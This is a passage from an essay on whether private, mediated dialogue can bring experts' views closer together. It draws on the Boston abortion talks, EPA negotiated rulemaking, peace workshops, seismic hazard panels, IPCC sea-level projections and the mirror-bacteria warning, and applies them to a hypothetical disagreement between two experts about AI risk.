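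When the six ended the secrecy, they published a joint account, *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001), which describes how frightened they were before the meetings. Hogan worried about a scandal if people thought she was treating abortion as a question on which reasonable people could differ. Kogut wondered how she would justify the time to her board. Podziba feared that the wrong person might find out about the meetings, because the threat of violence remained.

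The organisers wanted the women to talk openly away from the media, build mutual respect, calm the public rhetoric and reduce the risk of another shooting. They did not ask them to look for common ground. The women attended as individuals, not as representatives. They agreed not to interrupt, grandstand or attack each other personally, and to keep the meetings secret unless all six agreed on how to go public. They also agreed to stop arguing for their cause, which some of them found agonising. Hogan never stopped hoping that the others would change their minds.

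When the pro-choice and pro-life women first met, in September 1995, they could not agree on what to call each other. Gamble refused to call the other side pro-life because she thought her own cause was pro-life too, and she still refused more than five years later. One side would not accept "unborn baby" and the other would not accept "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus". They also listed their "hot buttons", words that made it almost impossible for some of them to think clearly. For the pro-choice women these included "murderers" and comparisons with the Holocaust, and for the pro-life women, "products of conception".

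The women sat in a circle, each next to someone from the opposing side, for up to four hours at a time. At one session, each explained why she had given so much of her life to the issue. After the fourth meeting they decided to continue until the first anniversary of the shootings, and they kept meeting after that. By January 2001 they had spent more than 150 hours together.

Their views on abortion did not converge. Fowler and colleagues write that their differences reflect two irreconcilable world views, and that all six became firmer in their own. More than two decades later, in The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Abortion Talks’*, Hogan said she had never had any respect for the others' position but had tremendous respect for them as people. Fowler said that repeatedly explaining her beliefs to people who rejected them had left her more committed to her activism.

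Their behaviour did change. Hogan told a radio interviewer that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder, and that calmer language was also better politics. She and Thorp attended the memorial service on the first anniversary, where Fowler and Gamble officiated. When a pro-life campaigner from Virginia announced he would come to Boston to support the gunman, McComish wrote to tell him he was not welcome, and Hogan and Thorp signed the letter. He stayed away, though nobody knows whether the letter was the reason. The pro-life women also warned Gamble when they thought she or others might be in immediate physical danger.

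These actions are better evidence of trust than the warm words, because a letter to an ally or a warning to an opponent can hurt the sender. Still, this account comes mostly from the six volunteers themselves, and there is no comparison group. Boston's activists might well have softened their language after two murders even without the meetings. A Boston Globe reporter noticed calmer language around the first anniversary, before anyone outside knew about the meetings, so the change was at least visible to someone with no stake in the dialogue.

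The six women spent years finding out exactly where they disagreed, and then published those disagreements under their own names. The text contains a separate statement of belief from each side and reports their quarrels, including one that broke out during the writing, when the pro-life women wanted to cite the Declaration of Independence and the pro-choice women objected.

### Moral disputes and disputes about probabilities

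The Boston dialogue changed how the six women treated each other but not what they believed. Because they had agreed not to try to persuade each other, this is weak evidence about whether mediated dialogue would change the beliefs of people who had agreed to argue well.

The subject of the disagreement also matters. The three pro-life women, as Catholics, held that every human life is sacred from conception, while the three pro-choice women recognised no single universal truth that settles such decisions. No experiment could show who was right. Ines and Martin disagree about what will happen, and some of the intermediate steps can be tested within months.

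People can also revise a probability in small steps. Ines can go from 0.1% to 0.5% without joining the other side or betraying anyone, and she can go back next month. Hogan couldn't make a similarly small change, because she believed that the right to life holds from conception, and saying it holds only most of the time would have meant giving up that belief.

But part of the AI dispute also concerns values, such as how much people today should give up to reduce a small risk to everyone who might live later. And just as Hogan feared a scandal, some skeptics fear that sitting down with the concerned would make a fantasy look respectable. In that respect, a mediator for AI experts could copy the Boston talks closely. The mediator should drop the ban on arguing, though, because experts need to argue in order to exchange evidence.

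### Negotiated rulemaking

Researchers can't learn much about averages from a single case like Boston. The largest body of evidence with comparison groups comes from US regulation. Normally a federal agency drafts a rule, publishes it, collects comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, campaign groups and its own staff, usually with a neutral facilitator, to write the draft together. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that members weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept. Supporters promised that this process would be quicker and prevent lawsuits.

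Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked both promises. He found 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed, and looked most closely at the 12 from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the method most:

| | Negotiated EPA rules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to final rule | 1,013 days | 1,108 days for 150 of the agency's more substantial rules |
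| Rules that someone challenged in court | 6 of 12 | 26% of all EPA rules, and 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

Negotiation therefore saved about three months at most, and the saving disappeared when Coglianese added three negotiated rules that the agency had not yet finished. An earlier comparison had found a saving of eleven months, but it included only four negotiated rules, which happened to be quick.

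The result for lawsuits was surprising because officials and scholars had long repeated that opponents challenged 80% of the EPA's rules. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. The true rate was about a third, so there was much less litigation to prevent than people had thought. In *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, Coglianese later estimated that court review blocks the EPA in only about 0.5% of its rulemakings.

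Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiation had no effect and each significant rule had a 35% chance of being challenged, opponents would still challenge six or more of the twelve about a fifth of the time. But the figures count heavily against the claim that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits, particularly because agencies tended to pick narrower rules with fewer affected parties, which should have been easier cases.

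Philip Harter, the lawyer who had done most to promote the method, rejected these findings. He argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Harter calculated a time saving of about 32%. He added that in every case that went to court, the final rule differed from what the committee had agreed. Coglianese replied at length in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

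With only twelve rules, one case can greatly change the average. A rule to protect farmworkers from pesticides took almost seven years after one of the parties left the negotiation. Excluding it lowers the average to 876 days and more than doubles the time saved. But parties sometimes walk out of negotiations, so any assessment of how well the method works has to include the cases where they did.

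Harter's point about the lawsuits is also weaker than it sounds, because many of the people who sue took no part in the negotiations. The committee on cleaner petrol reached what one report called a "nearly litigation-proof agreement", but within ten days of the final rule, an oil industry association and Texaco had sued. A trade association of tanker-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, also sued. Venezuela and Brazil then challenged the rule successfully at the World Trade Organization. Eight AI experts who reach a private agreement should expect similar challenges from the hundreds of colleagues they didn't consult.

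### What the negotiators thought of it

Time and lawsuits are narrow measures of a conversation. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports a study in which Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin first interviewed more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations. The participants' overall ratings averaged 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 79% were positive. Participants most often reported learning about the other parties' positions and the reasons for them. They named each other as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the agency.

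In a second phase, Kerwin and Langbein compared negotiated rules with conventional ones. The negotiators reported more learning, better rules and greater satisfaction. Coglianese read the same results as more mixed. Negotiators more often said they had learned about science, other people's positions and how to negotiate, while participants in conventional rulemaking more often said they had learned about the rule itself, the law or the agency. Negotiators also spent about six times as much professional staff time, which could explain some of the additional learning they reported.

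People who have worked on an agreement for months have a motive to think well of it. Several participants told the interviewers that the longer and harder they worked, the more important it became to succeed. Freeman and Langbein accept that this could explain some of the participants' satisfaction, but argue that it hardly matters, because a rule that the affected parties regard as legitimate is valuable whatever the psychology behind their view. They also point out that 95% of participants named something they disliked about the process.

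That answer is reasonable for a regulator who needs companies to comply, but it doesn't show whether the evidence has brought experts' views closer together.

Freeman and Langbein had found no sign that negotiation increased the influence of powerful groups. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, later concluded, however, that negotiated rulemaking appeared more responsive to participants than the conventional process but might produce more unequal outcomes. An AI dialogue could have a similar problem if one camp has salaried staff to prepare its papers and the other relies on professors who also have to teach.

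### The pull towards vague agreement

The two sides in this academic dispute also disagree about whether talks should aim for consensus. Freeman and Langbein doubt that looser policy dialogues could produce the same sense of legitimacy. Coglianese suspects that people would learn just as much in equally intensive workshops that didn't seek agreement. Nobody had compared such workshops with consensus-seeking talks, so the studies don't show who is right about learning.

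Coglianese has the better evidence on the quality of agreements. In *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, he argues that seeking consensus leads people to choose tractable issues over important ones, write imprecisely, and settle for the lowest common denominator. He argues that it also takes more time, raises unrealistic expectations, and creates new disputes, such as over what the agreement meant.

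In the late 1990s, the EPA's Common Sense Initiative, which the agency called a "bold experiment", brought together officials, campaigners and representatives of six industries to find better ways to regulate. Coglianese and Allen (2003) reviewed its projects in *Building Sector-Based Consensus* and found quite modest achievements at best. Because everything needed consensus and progress was slow, participants turned to work nobody would oppose, such as writing training manuals and case studies.

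An AI dialogue that also required participants to agree could easily spend its last afternoon agreeing on definitions. This risk is probably greater for beliefs than for regulations, because people can't trade beliefs as they trade the clauses of a rule. Dropping the requirement to agree removes the problem, and the Boston women met without one for more than five years.

### Unofficial diplomacy

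Diplomats use the term Track II for unofficial talks between influential people from opposing sides, held apart from formal negotiation. These talks aim to change how participants think without asking them to sign anything. The best-developed version is the problem-solving workshop of Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who ran such workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s onwards. Some Track II talks now deal with AI.

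Kelman usually invited three to six people from each side. They were members of parliament, journalists, former officials or academics, influential enough for leaders to listen to them but, unlike diplomats, not bound by official instructions. Each side first met separately with the organisers for several hours. The joint workshop then lasted two or three days, and a small panel of social scientists guided the discussion. The organisers kept no public record and did not expect the participants to reach an agreement.

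The order of the discussion mattered. Participants began with their own side's needs and fears, and they were not supposed to propose solutions until each side understood what the other could not do without. Next they looked for ideas that would meet both sets of needs, and only after that did they discuss the political obstacles at home and how each side could help the other overcome them. Kelman asked people to analyse the conflict as a shared problem rather than have the usual argument about who had started it.

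Under this approach, Ines and Martin would begin a dialogue about AI with their fears rather than their forecasts. Martin might say he fears a mistake nobody can undo. Ines might say she fears governments handing control of a general technology to a few companies on the basis of a story. Each could then ask what evidence or policy would ease the other's fear. They might find measures they both support, though neither would have a new reason to change their estimate of the risk.

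Kelman wanted the workshops to change the participants and, through them, official policy. These aims conflict, because the more participants change their views during a workshop, the less their own side trusts them when they get home. Several members of a group that met between 1990 and 1993 went on to become negotiators or advisers in the official peace talks. This is encouraging, but Kelman had picked them because they were influential, so some might have taken those roles anyway.

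Better-controlled evidence comes from programmes for ordinary participants. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, studied a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, where the government and Tamil separatists had fought for two decades. They compared the people who attended with two control groups. A year later, the participants showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group and gave more money when offered a chance to help poor children from that group. Politeness to the organisers could more easily explain the reported empathy than the donations, which required participants to give up money.

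An experiment by Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) supports the idea that such goodwill can last. They randomly assigned Hindu and Muslim teenage boys in West Bengal to a two-week camp or a control group. A year later, the campers had twice as many friends from the other religion as the control group. By contrast, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reports that a randomised reconciliation exercise at the University of Colombo may have had only a limited effect on attitudes, partly because it was short.

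None of these programmes measured whether the two sides came to agree about the facts of their conflict. They involved strangers from groups that had learned to fear each other, whereas many AI experts on opposite sides share a profession and some already know each other, so a workshop would have less hostility to remove. But if a four-day workshop can still affect how people behave a year later, a good AI dialogue might make opponents willing to read each other's drafts and answer awkward questions by email long after it ends.

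### Does confidentiality make people candid?

Nearly all mediators promise confidentiality, and most consider it essential to honest talk. American lawyers have argued for decades about whether anyone has shown that it is. The dispute is over the mediation privilege, a legal rule that stops a court from hearing what people said during mediation. Lawrence Freedman and Michael Prigoff made the standard case for the privilege in 1986, arguing that people won't admit a weakness or suggest a compromise if their opponent can quote it to a judge after the talks fail.

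In the same year, Eric Green, a law professor and mediator, published *A Heretical View of the Mediation Privilege*. He pointed out that mediation was already thriving without a blanket privilege, that existing law partly protected settlement offers, and that campaigners for the privilege had very little data. Twelve years later, Scott Hughes made the same complaint, writing in the title of his article that the case for the privilege "still has not been made". The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law for US states, nevertheless included a privilege in 2001, based on the argument from candour.

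The critics are right that the evidence is thin, but their point is narrower than it first appears. Few people who enter mediation have read the law on privilege. They hear the mediator promise confidentiality, and mediators do that whether or not the local privilege is strong. Comparing places with and without a strong privilege would therefore show only what the legal protection adds to the promise. AI experts are in any case less worried about a court ordering disclosure than about another participant leaking a screenshot.

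Negotiated rulemaking shows that opponents can learn from each other without secrecy, since the law generally requires those committees to meet in public. The mediator and planning scholar Lawrence Susskind describes a dispute over a development project in which about forty representatives reach a signed agreement after a year of "highly transparent" mediated talks. But as members of the rulemaking committees came to trust each other, they did more of their business in informal conversations. The most common reason they gave for useful information being missing, at 31%, was that somebody had it and did not share it. Closing the meetings to the public might not have helped much, because a company often wants to keep its data from competitors in the same negotiation.

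The Boston talks suggest a different reason for secrecy. Hogan said that if people in her own movement had known about the talks, they would have thought she was caving in, so she needed secrecy to attend at all. Neither she nor anyone else can tell from memory whether it also made her speak more frankly. But even Coglianese, who doubts much else about mediated consensus, kept his interviews with EPA staff off the record "to ensure candor".

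An organiser who planned several AI dialogues could test separately how confidentiality affects attendance and candour. To test attendance, the organiser could promise a randomly chosen half of the invitees that their attendance would be kept secret, then compare how many in each half accepted. To test candour, the organiser could wait until participants had arrived, randomly choose which groups would have their remarks published without names, and count how often participants in each group contradicted their own published work.

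## Expert panels on earthquakes, ice sheets and mirror bacteria

Scientific panels sometimes have to judge how likely an unprecedented disaster is, which mediators in policy disputes seldom have to do. Seismologists have estimated the risk of severe shaking at nuclear plants in regions where large earthquakes are very rare, climate scientists have tried to estimate how fast an ice sheet could break up, and biologists have assessed the danger of mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. They did much of this work in private, but none of them set out to test whether privacy helps.

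### Two answers for the same nuclear plants

In 1886 a major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. About a century later, the US Geological Survey advised the nuclear regulator that a similar one might strike elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. This advice prompted two large studies of the nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the regulator, covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. Both drew on large groups of earth scientists to estimate the yearly probability of shaking above a given strength at each plant.

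The studies ranked the plants in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's probabilities were consistently higher. The National Research Council, which later reviewed attempts to solve the problem, describes the original gap between the average results as "orders of magnitude". The medians were much closer, because an average of probabilities depends mostly on the largest ones. If four experts say 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth says 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800. A minority of high answers also raised the average above the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

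Livermore first traced the gap to different inputs. For example, the two teams had used different models of how shaking weakens with distance, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. This didn't explain why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. According to the National Research Council, further work at Livermore found that the underlying cause was how the organisers had questioned the experts. Once the researchers allowed for that, the two teams' results differed only by small factors.

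The regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI had meanwhile set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), is more cautious about the cause. The committee says no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged, and it did not search either study for errors. But after reviewing many such studies, it concluded that they usually disagree because of procedure rather than earth science.

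Some of the procedural faults were obvious. In Livermore's first study, experts gave weights to a set of existing models of ground shaking. The organisers deliberately gave them very little contact with each other, to avoid influencing them, and the staff then combined the answers mechanically. In other studies, experts supplied numbers without seeing what those numbers implied about how often large earthquakes would occur. Some experts argued for their own models when the organisers wanted them to judge everybody's. Part of the gap between Ines and Martin could have similar causes, if nobody has shown either of them what their forecast implies about the next five years.

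### A facilitator who also writes the answer

For the most contentious questions, SSHAC designed a role called the technical facilitator/integrator, usually filled by a team of two or three people. At least one should know the subject as well as the panellists do, and another should be skilled at eliciting probabilities from people. The team runs the discussion and then combines the panel's judgments into a single result, for which it takes responsibility. It can reduce the weight of a panellist's answer or, in rare cases, remove the panellist, which a mediator in the sense used so far cannot do.

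The procedure starts with a specialist's written review of the available data, which everyone reads before the first workshop. There, reviewers present the strengths and weaknesses of each method, and the group discusses the methods' logic before anyone compares numbers. Next, people who know particular models well run them on the same list of cases, such as an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. The panellists make their own estimates for the same cases, using any mixture of models they like.

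At the second workshop, the facilitators display all these estimates side by side and go through the differences. Some come from misunderstandings about definitions or data. The facilitators may also ask a panellist to explain an argument back to the person who made it. Panellists then revise their estimates, talk to the facilitators individually and write down their reasons.

SSHAC distinguishes between a proponent, who defends one model, and an evaluator, who weighs all of them. The same person can do both jobs at different times, but everyone must know which one they are doing. This rule would be useful for experts on AI. Martin might spend a morning defending his account of how an AI system could escape human control, then spend the afternoon dividing 100 points between that account and Ines's reasons for thinking people would stop it. Dividing the points would let him express doubt without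 giving up his position.

### Agreeing on what the experts disagree about

SSHAC's most useful idea for the AI dispute is that "consensus" can mean four different things. The right-hand column applies each to Ines and Martin:

| Type | What the experts agree on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model or one value | Both expect AI to automate AI research in 2032 |
| 2 | One probability distribution | Both give the same probability for every possible year |
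| 3 | A distribution that represents the panel | Both accept a summary of the views in the room |
| 4 | A distribution that represents all informed experts | Both accept a summary of the views in the field |

The first two types of agreement require people to share a belief, while the other two require only that they accept a description of their differences as fair. Ines and Martin could do that without either of them changing a forecast. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), the committee says it seeks the fourth type and considers the first almost impossible to reach on some questions. Facilitators should tell panellists at the start that they don't have to reach a consensus, so that continued disagreement doesn't feel like failure.

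When SSHAC tried this on models of ground shaking, the experts still disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they divided weights among all the models, their weights were very similar. One participant said it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees". Asking each expert for a single best model had made them look further apart than they were. The same could be true of some AI experts, though probably not of Ines and Martin, whose forecasts already account for their doubts and still differ by a factor of 300.

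A description of disagreement can also be so bland that anyone could sign it, such as a statement that experts put the risk between 0.1% and 30%. It becomes informative when it includes the share of the field that holds each view, the assumptions behind each forecast and the evidence that would distinguish between them. SSHAC requires this kind of record, including a written justification from every expert, so its panels were much less secret than the talks in Boston.

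The approach also has to deal with experts whose answers are far from everyone else's. Budnitz and colleagues mention one who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, that person would have a fifth of the weight. If nobody else among a hundred specialists would agree, SSHAC would give that view a weight of one in a hundred. In the earlier example, giving that weight to the expert who said 1 in 1,000 would lower the average from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

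This is sensible if the aim is to describe a profession's views, but the profession may be wrong. SSHAC reserves the treatment for people who can't support their view with data or reasoning that the other panellists accept, and the two camps in the AI debate disagree about what counts as good reasoning and who belongs to the informed community. Martin might count only people who have studied how AI could escape human control, while Ines might reply that the people who choose to study that are mostly those already worried about it. They would have to agree on who counts as informed before they could agree on a distribution, and each would know which definition favours their side.

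The committee had tried its method for combining estimates of ground shaking at only one workshop when it published its advice. Geologists then used the process to assess volcanic hazard at a site in Nevada, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that seismic studies have applied it consistently since. This record shows that experts can work this way and that a regulator finds the results usable, but not that the probabilities are right, because checking a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 against events would take too long.

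### The ice that the climate panel left out

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had to decide what to publish about ice sheets when its authors couldn't agree. The scientists who write IPCC reports meet in closed sessions and keep their drafts confidential until publication, though the IPCC later releases the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

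The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by between 9 and 88 centimetres from 1990 to 2100. In 2002 the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Several large glaciers in Greenland sped up too. Models had not predicted these changes and could not reproduce them, so many of the authors no longer trusted the models to predict what would happen to the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which could raise the sea by several metres if it collapsed. They could not agree on an alternative.

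The 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for sea-level rise by the 2090s and stated that this excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. If the flow increased in proportion to temperature, the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 centimetres. The report said that larger values could not be excluded, but that too little was known to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

This was an honest account of what they did and didn't know, but it was easy to misread. The highest number in the table was 59 centimetres, down from 88 in 2001, even though the news about the ice was getting worse. The IPCC explained that the 2001 range would have been similar if it had treated uncertainty the same way. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a number, and the only full range in the table left out the process that worried glaciologists most.

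Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer interviewed IPCC authors for *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012). They found that the projection was missing partly because of new evidence and partly because of how the IPCC had chosen the authors and divided them into writing groups. SSHAC reached a similar conclusion about earthquakes, that organisers can influence the result through decisions unrelated to the science.

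In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), the three of them and Keynyn Brysse argued more broadly that climate scientists tend to err towards less alarming predictions, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science. They pointed out that sea level and Arctic sea ice had both changed faster than the IPCC's central projections. They suggested that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for other conclusions. Fear of being accused of alarmism may also make scientists more cautious.

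If they are right, a closed meeting won't remove the bias, because the scientists will still follow their professional norms. Privacy might ease the fear of outside critics, but IPCC authors know they will eventually have to defend a public text.

The IPCC's record of predictions is more mixed than the phrase "least drama" implies, as Brysse and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, but the world then warmed more slowly. Part of the 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was a gross exaggeration. That error came from a different working group, on the effects of climate change, so it does not refute a claim about the physical scientists, but it shows that IPCC assessments can overstate changes as well as understate them.

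In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's mid-1990s sea-level projections with three decades of measurements. The central projection was a rise of about 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by about 9. The projected total was therefore close, but the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by about 2 centimetres. This supports Brysse and colleagues on ice but weakens their case on sea level as a whole.

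The IPCC might not have done better by adopting the most alarming model available, either. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed very high. Their revised estimate in 2021 was about a third of a metre. Excluding a new and disputed mechanism can be reasonable, but doing so in 2007 left readers with no estimate for the worst outcomes.

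The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, based on processes its authors understood fairly well. It separately warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Experts who doubted the extreme case and those who feared it could both accept this presentation, much as in SSHAC's fourth type of consensus.

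A joint text on AI could repeat the mistake of 2007 without its writers noticing. Suppose Ines and Martin agree to include only dangers for which there is a widely accepted model. They might keep fraud and cyberattacks and leave out the loss of human control over AI, which has no such model. Martin would have conceded nothing, but readers would see a text that omits most of his reasons for worry. If the two can't agree on a number for the disputed danger, they should say so next to the numbers they do agree on, and give each side's estimate.

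### How biologists turned against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms of all these molecules. It can't evolve from existing bacteria, because evolution would have to reverse all of them at once, but scientists may one day be able to build it.

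In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, says they were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria, which might teach them about the origin of life and manufacture long-lasting drugs. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that "everybody" thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. That year the foundation awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of the recipients.

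Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out in the 1990s that natural life would have no defence against an escaped mirror organism, but hardly anyone followed this up while the technology seemed remote. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of catastrophic risk research, began supporting MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including mirror life. He grew more worried as he read about immunology and ecology.

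Esvelt first described his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman at a restaurant near Washington in February 2022, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman didn't find one, so he asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, and they couldn't reassure him either. Zimmer (2024) reports that Esvelt also took his concerns to Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff. They brought Adamala and other mirror-cell researchers together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists.

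Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asked them to refute it. In early 2024, Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited Glass at his institute. Glass at first thought the danger couldn't be real. As they went through the arguments and counterarguments, he began to feel ill because he realised that much of his work over 20 years might be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

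The group wrote a 299-page technical report and a short article for *Science*. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the United Nations, several governments and research funders. Glass says they were trying "to not blindside anybody". In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

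The conversations were private in that the group did not announce them. A manuscript of the article has "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" at the top of each page, but this may only reflect the usual secrecy before publication. Neither Ornes nor Adamala and colleagues describe a neutral mediator or a formal promise to keep remarks unattributed. Open Philanthropy could hardly have been neutral, since it had funded Esvelt's work and existed partly to look for such risks. AI skeptics would probably object to a convener with that background.

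The technical report discusses a reason for secrecy that has little to do with reputations. Drawing attention to a danger can help people who want to cause it. The group decided to publish anyway because, without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably keep developing the technology until somebody built a mirror bacterium. Publishing early also gave little practical help to anyone malicious, since building one would still take many skilled people, a large budget and years of work.

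### The arguments that moved them

The case for danger has several steps, which specialists in different fields had to check. A mirror bacterium would first need food. Many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could too. It would then have to survive inside an animal, where the immune system recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Mirror molecules may not fit the receptors, and experiments show that immune cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments they need to start a full response. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

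The group also considered ways to contain the danger. Scientists could make the bacterium dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and a malicious engineer could remove it. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat every infected forest or insect population. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they can't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species.

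Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind over one technical question: whether an immune system would notice a mirror-bacteria infection in time. He wasn't worried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked at what has to happen before the body makes antibodies. The cells that first detect and capture an invader rely on receptors and proteins that are handed, so they might never alert the rest of the immune system. He later signed the warning.

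Adamala needed information from outside her field. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she writes that she had worked on one part of the problem and was not equipped to judge the effects on ecosystems or human health. The group could not think of a way that was certain to make mirror life safe, which convinced her that nobody should build it. Her change of mind is more credible because it meant giving up a line of research that excited her.

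The joint warning was also substantive. It calls for an end to efforts to create mirror bacteria, and Adamala and Glass would presumably have refused to sign such a text in 2019. It also commits its authors to specific limits, such as a ban on making a complete mirror genome, and says which research on mirror molecules should continue.

### Who still disagrees

Some scientists remain unconvinced in 2026. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". *Mirror life*, the group's slides for an April 2025 talk, estimates that scientists could build one in 10 to 30 years, so part of this disagreement is about how far ahead to look. Zhu also thinks that general safety guidelines should cover all unnatural molecules and organisms, including mirror ones.

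Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or that they would be dangerous if they did. He puts them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of cells occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Researchers could test how far that protection extends by experimenting with mirror molecules, without building a whole organism. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis.

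Experts largely agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium now, but even those who accept the danger disagree about which research to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the machines cells use to make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them as a cheaper way to make drugs, and sees a large gap between a ribosome and an organism.

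### Privacy, evidence or low stakes

New technical analysis explains the change better than privacy does. Hand and Adamala both cite facts from outside their own work, and Relman says every specialist he consulted found something new in the argument. Chemists hadn't known how far synthetic biologists had got, and biologists hadn't known that chemists could make such large mirror molecules. Honest discussion should work well here, because people held different information and had no long public record of denying the danger.

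Privacy may still have helped. It gave the group time to look for errors before newspapers could report a threat to life on Earth, and it let Glass react to the argument privately. But the same arguments seem to have persuaded people in more open settings. About 300 people attended a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California in February 2025, two months after the warning appeared. According to a report in *Science* quoted in the group's slides, no one there argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweigh the risks. Some attendees may have kept quiet, and the well-known names on the warning may have influenced others, so this is only modest evidence that privacy was unnecessary.

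Agreement was probably easier because most of the 38 could support a ban without harming their own careers. According to the same slides, few researchers were actively working towards mirror bacteria, and the concrete benefits were few. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Even Adamala and Glass could continue much of their other work. Zhu's laboratory would have more to lose if governments drew the line early. This may have influenced his view, but it is no reason to dismiss him, because he knows from experience how hard it is to make mirror molecules.

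Nobody appears to have measured the experts' beliefs before and after the discussions. According to the published warning, most of its authors were initially skeptical, but this is a recollection, without numbers, from people who ended up agreeing. The published accounts also don't say how many of the experts whom Relman and others consulted remained unconvinced. Without that number, we can't judge from the 38 signatures how persuasive the argument was.

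The authors may also disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. People would lose so little by giving up mirror bacteria that they could support doing so whether they put that probability at 1% or 50%. The warning therefore shows that the authors agree on policy and that several prominent researchers changed their views, but it does not show belief convergence in the strict sense.

It also shows what a rule based on the field's views could miss. If someone had used SSHAC's method in 2021 to summarise synthetic biologists' views on mirror life, Esvelt's view would have received almost no weight. Three years later, some of the field's leaders shared it. A mediator working on AI should therefore record how common each view is, but also ask whether anyone can answer the arguments for the rare ones.

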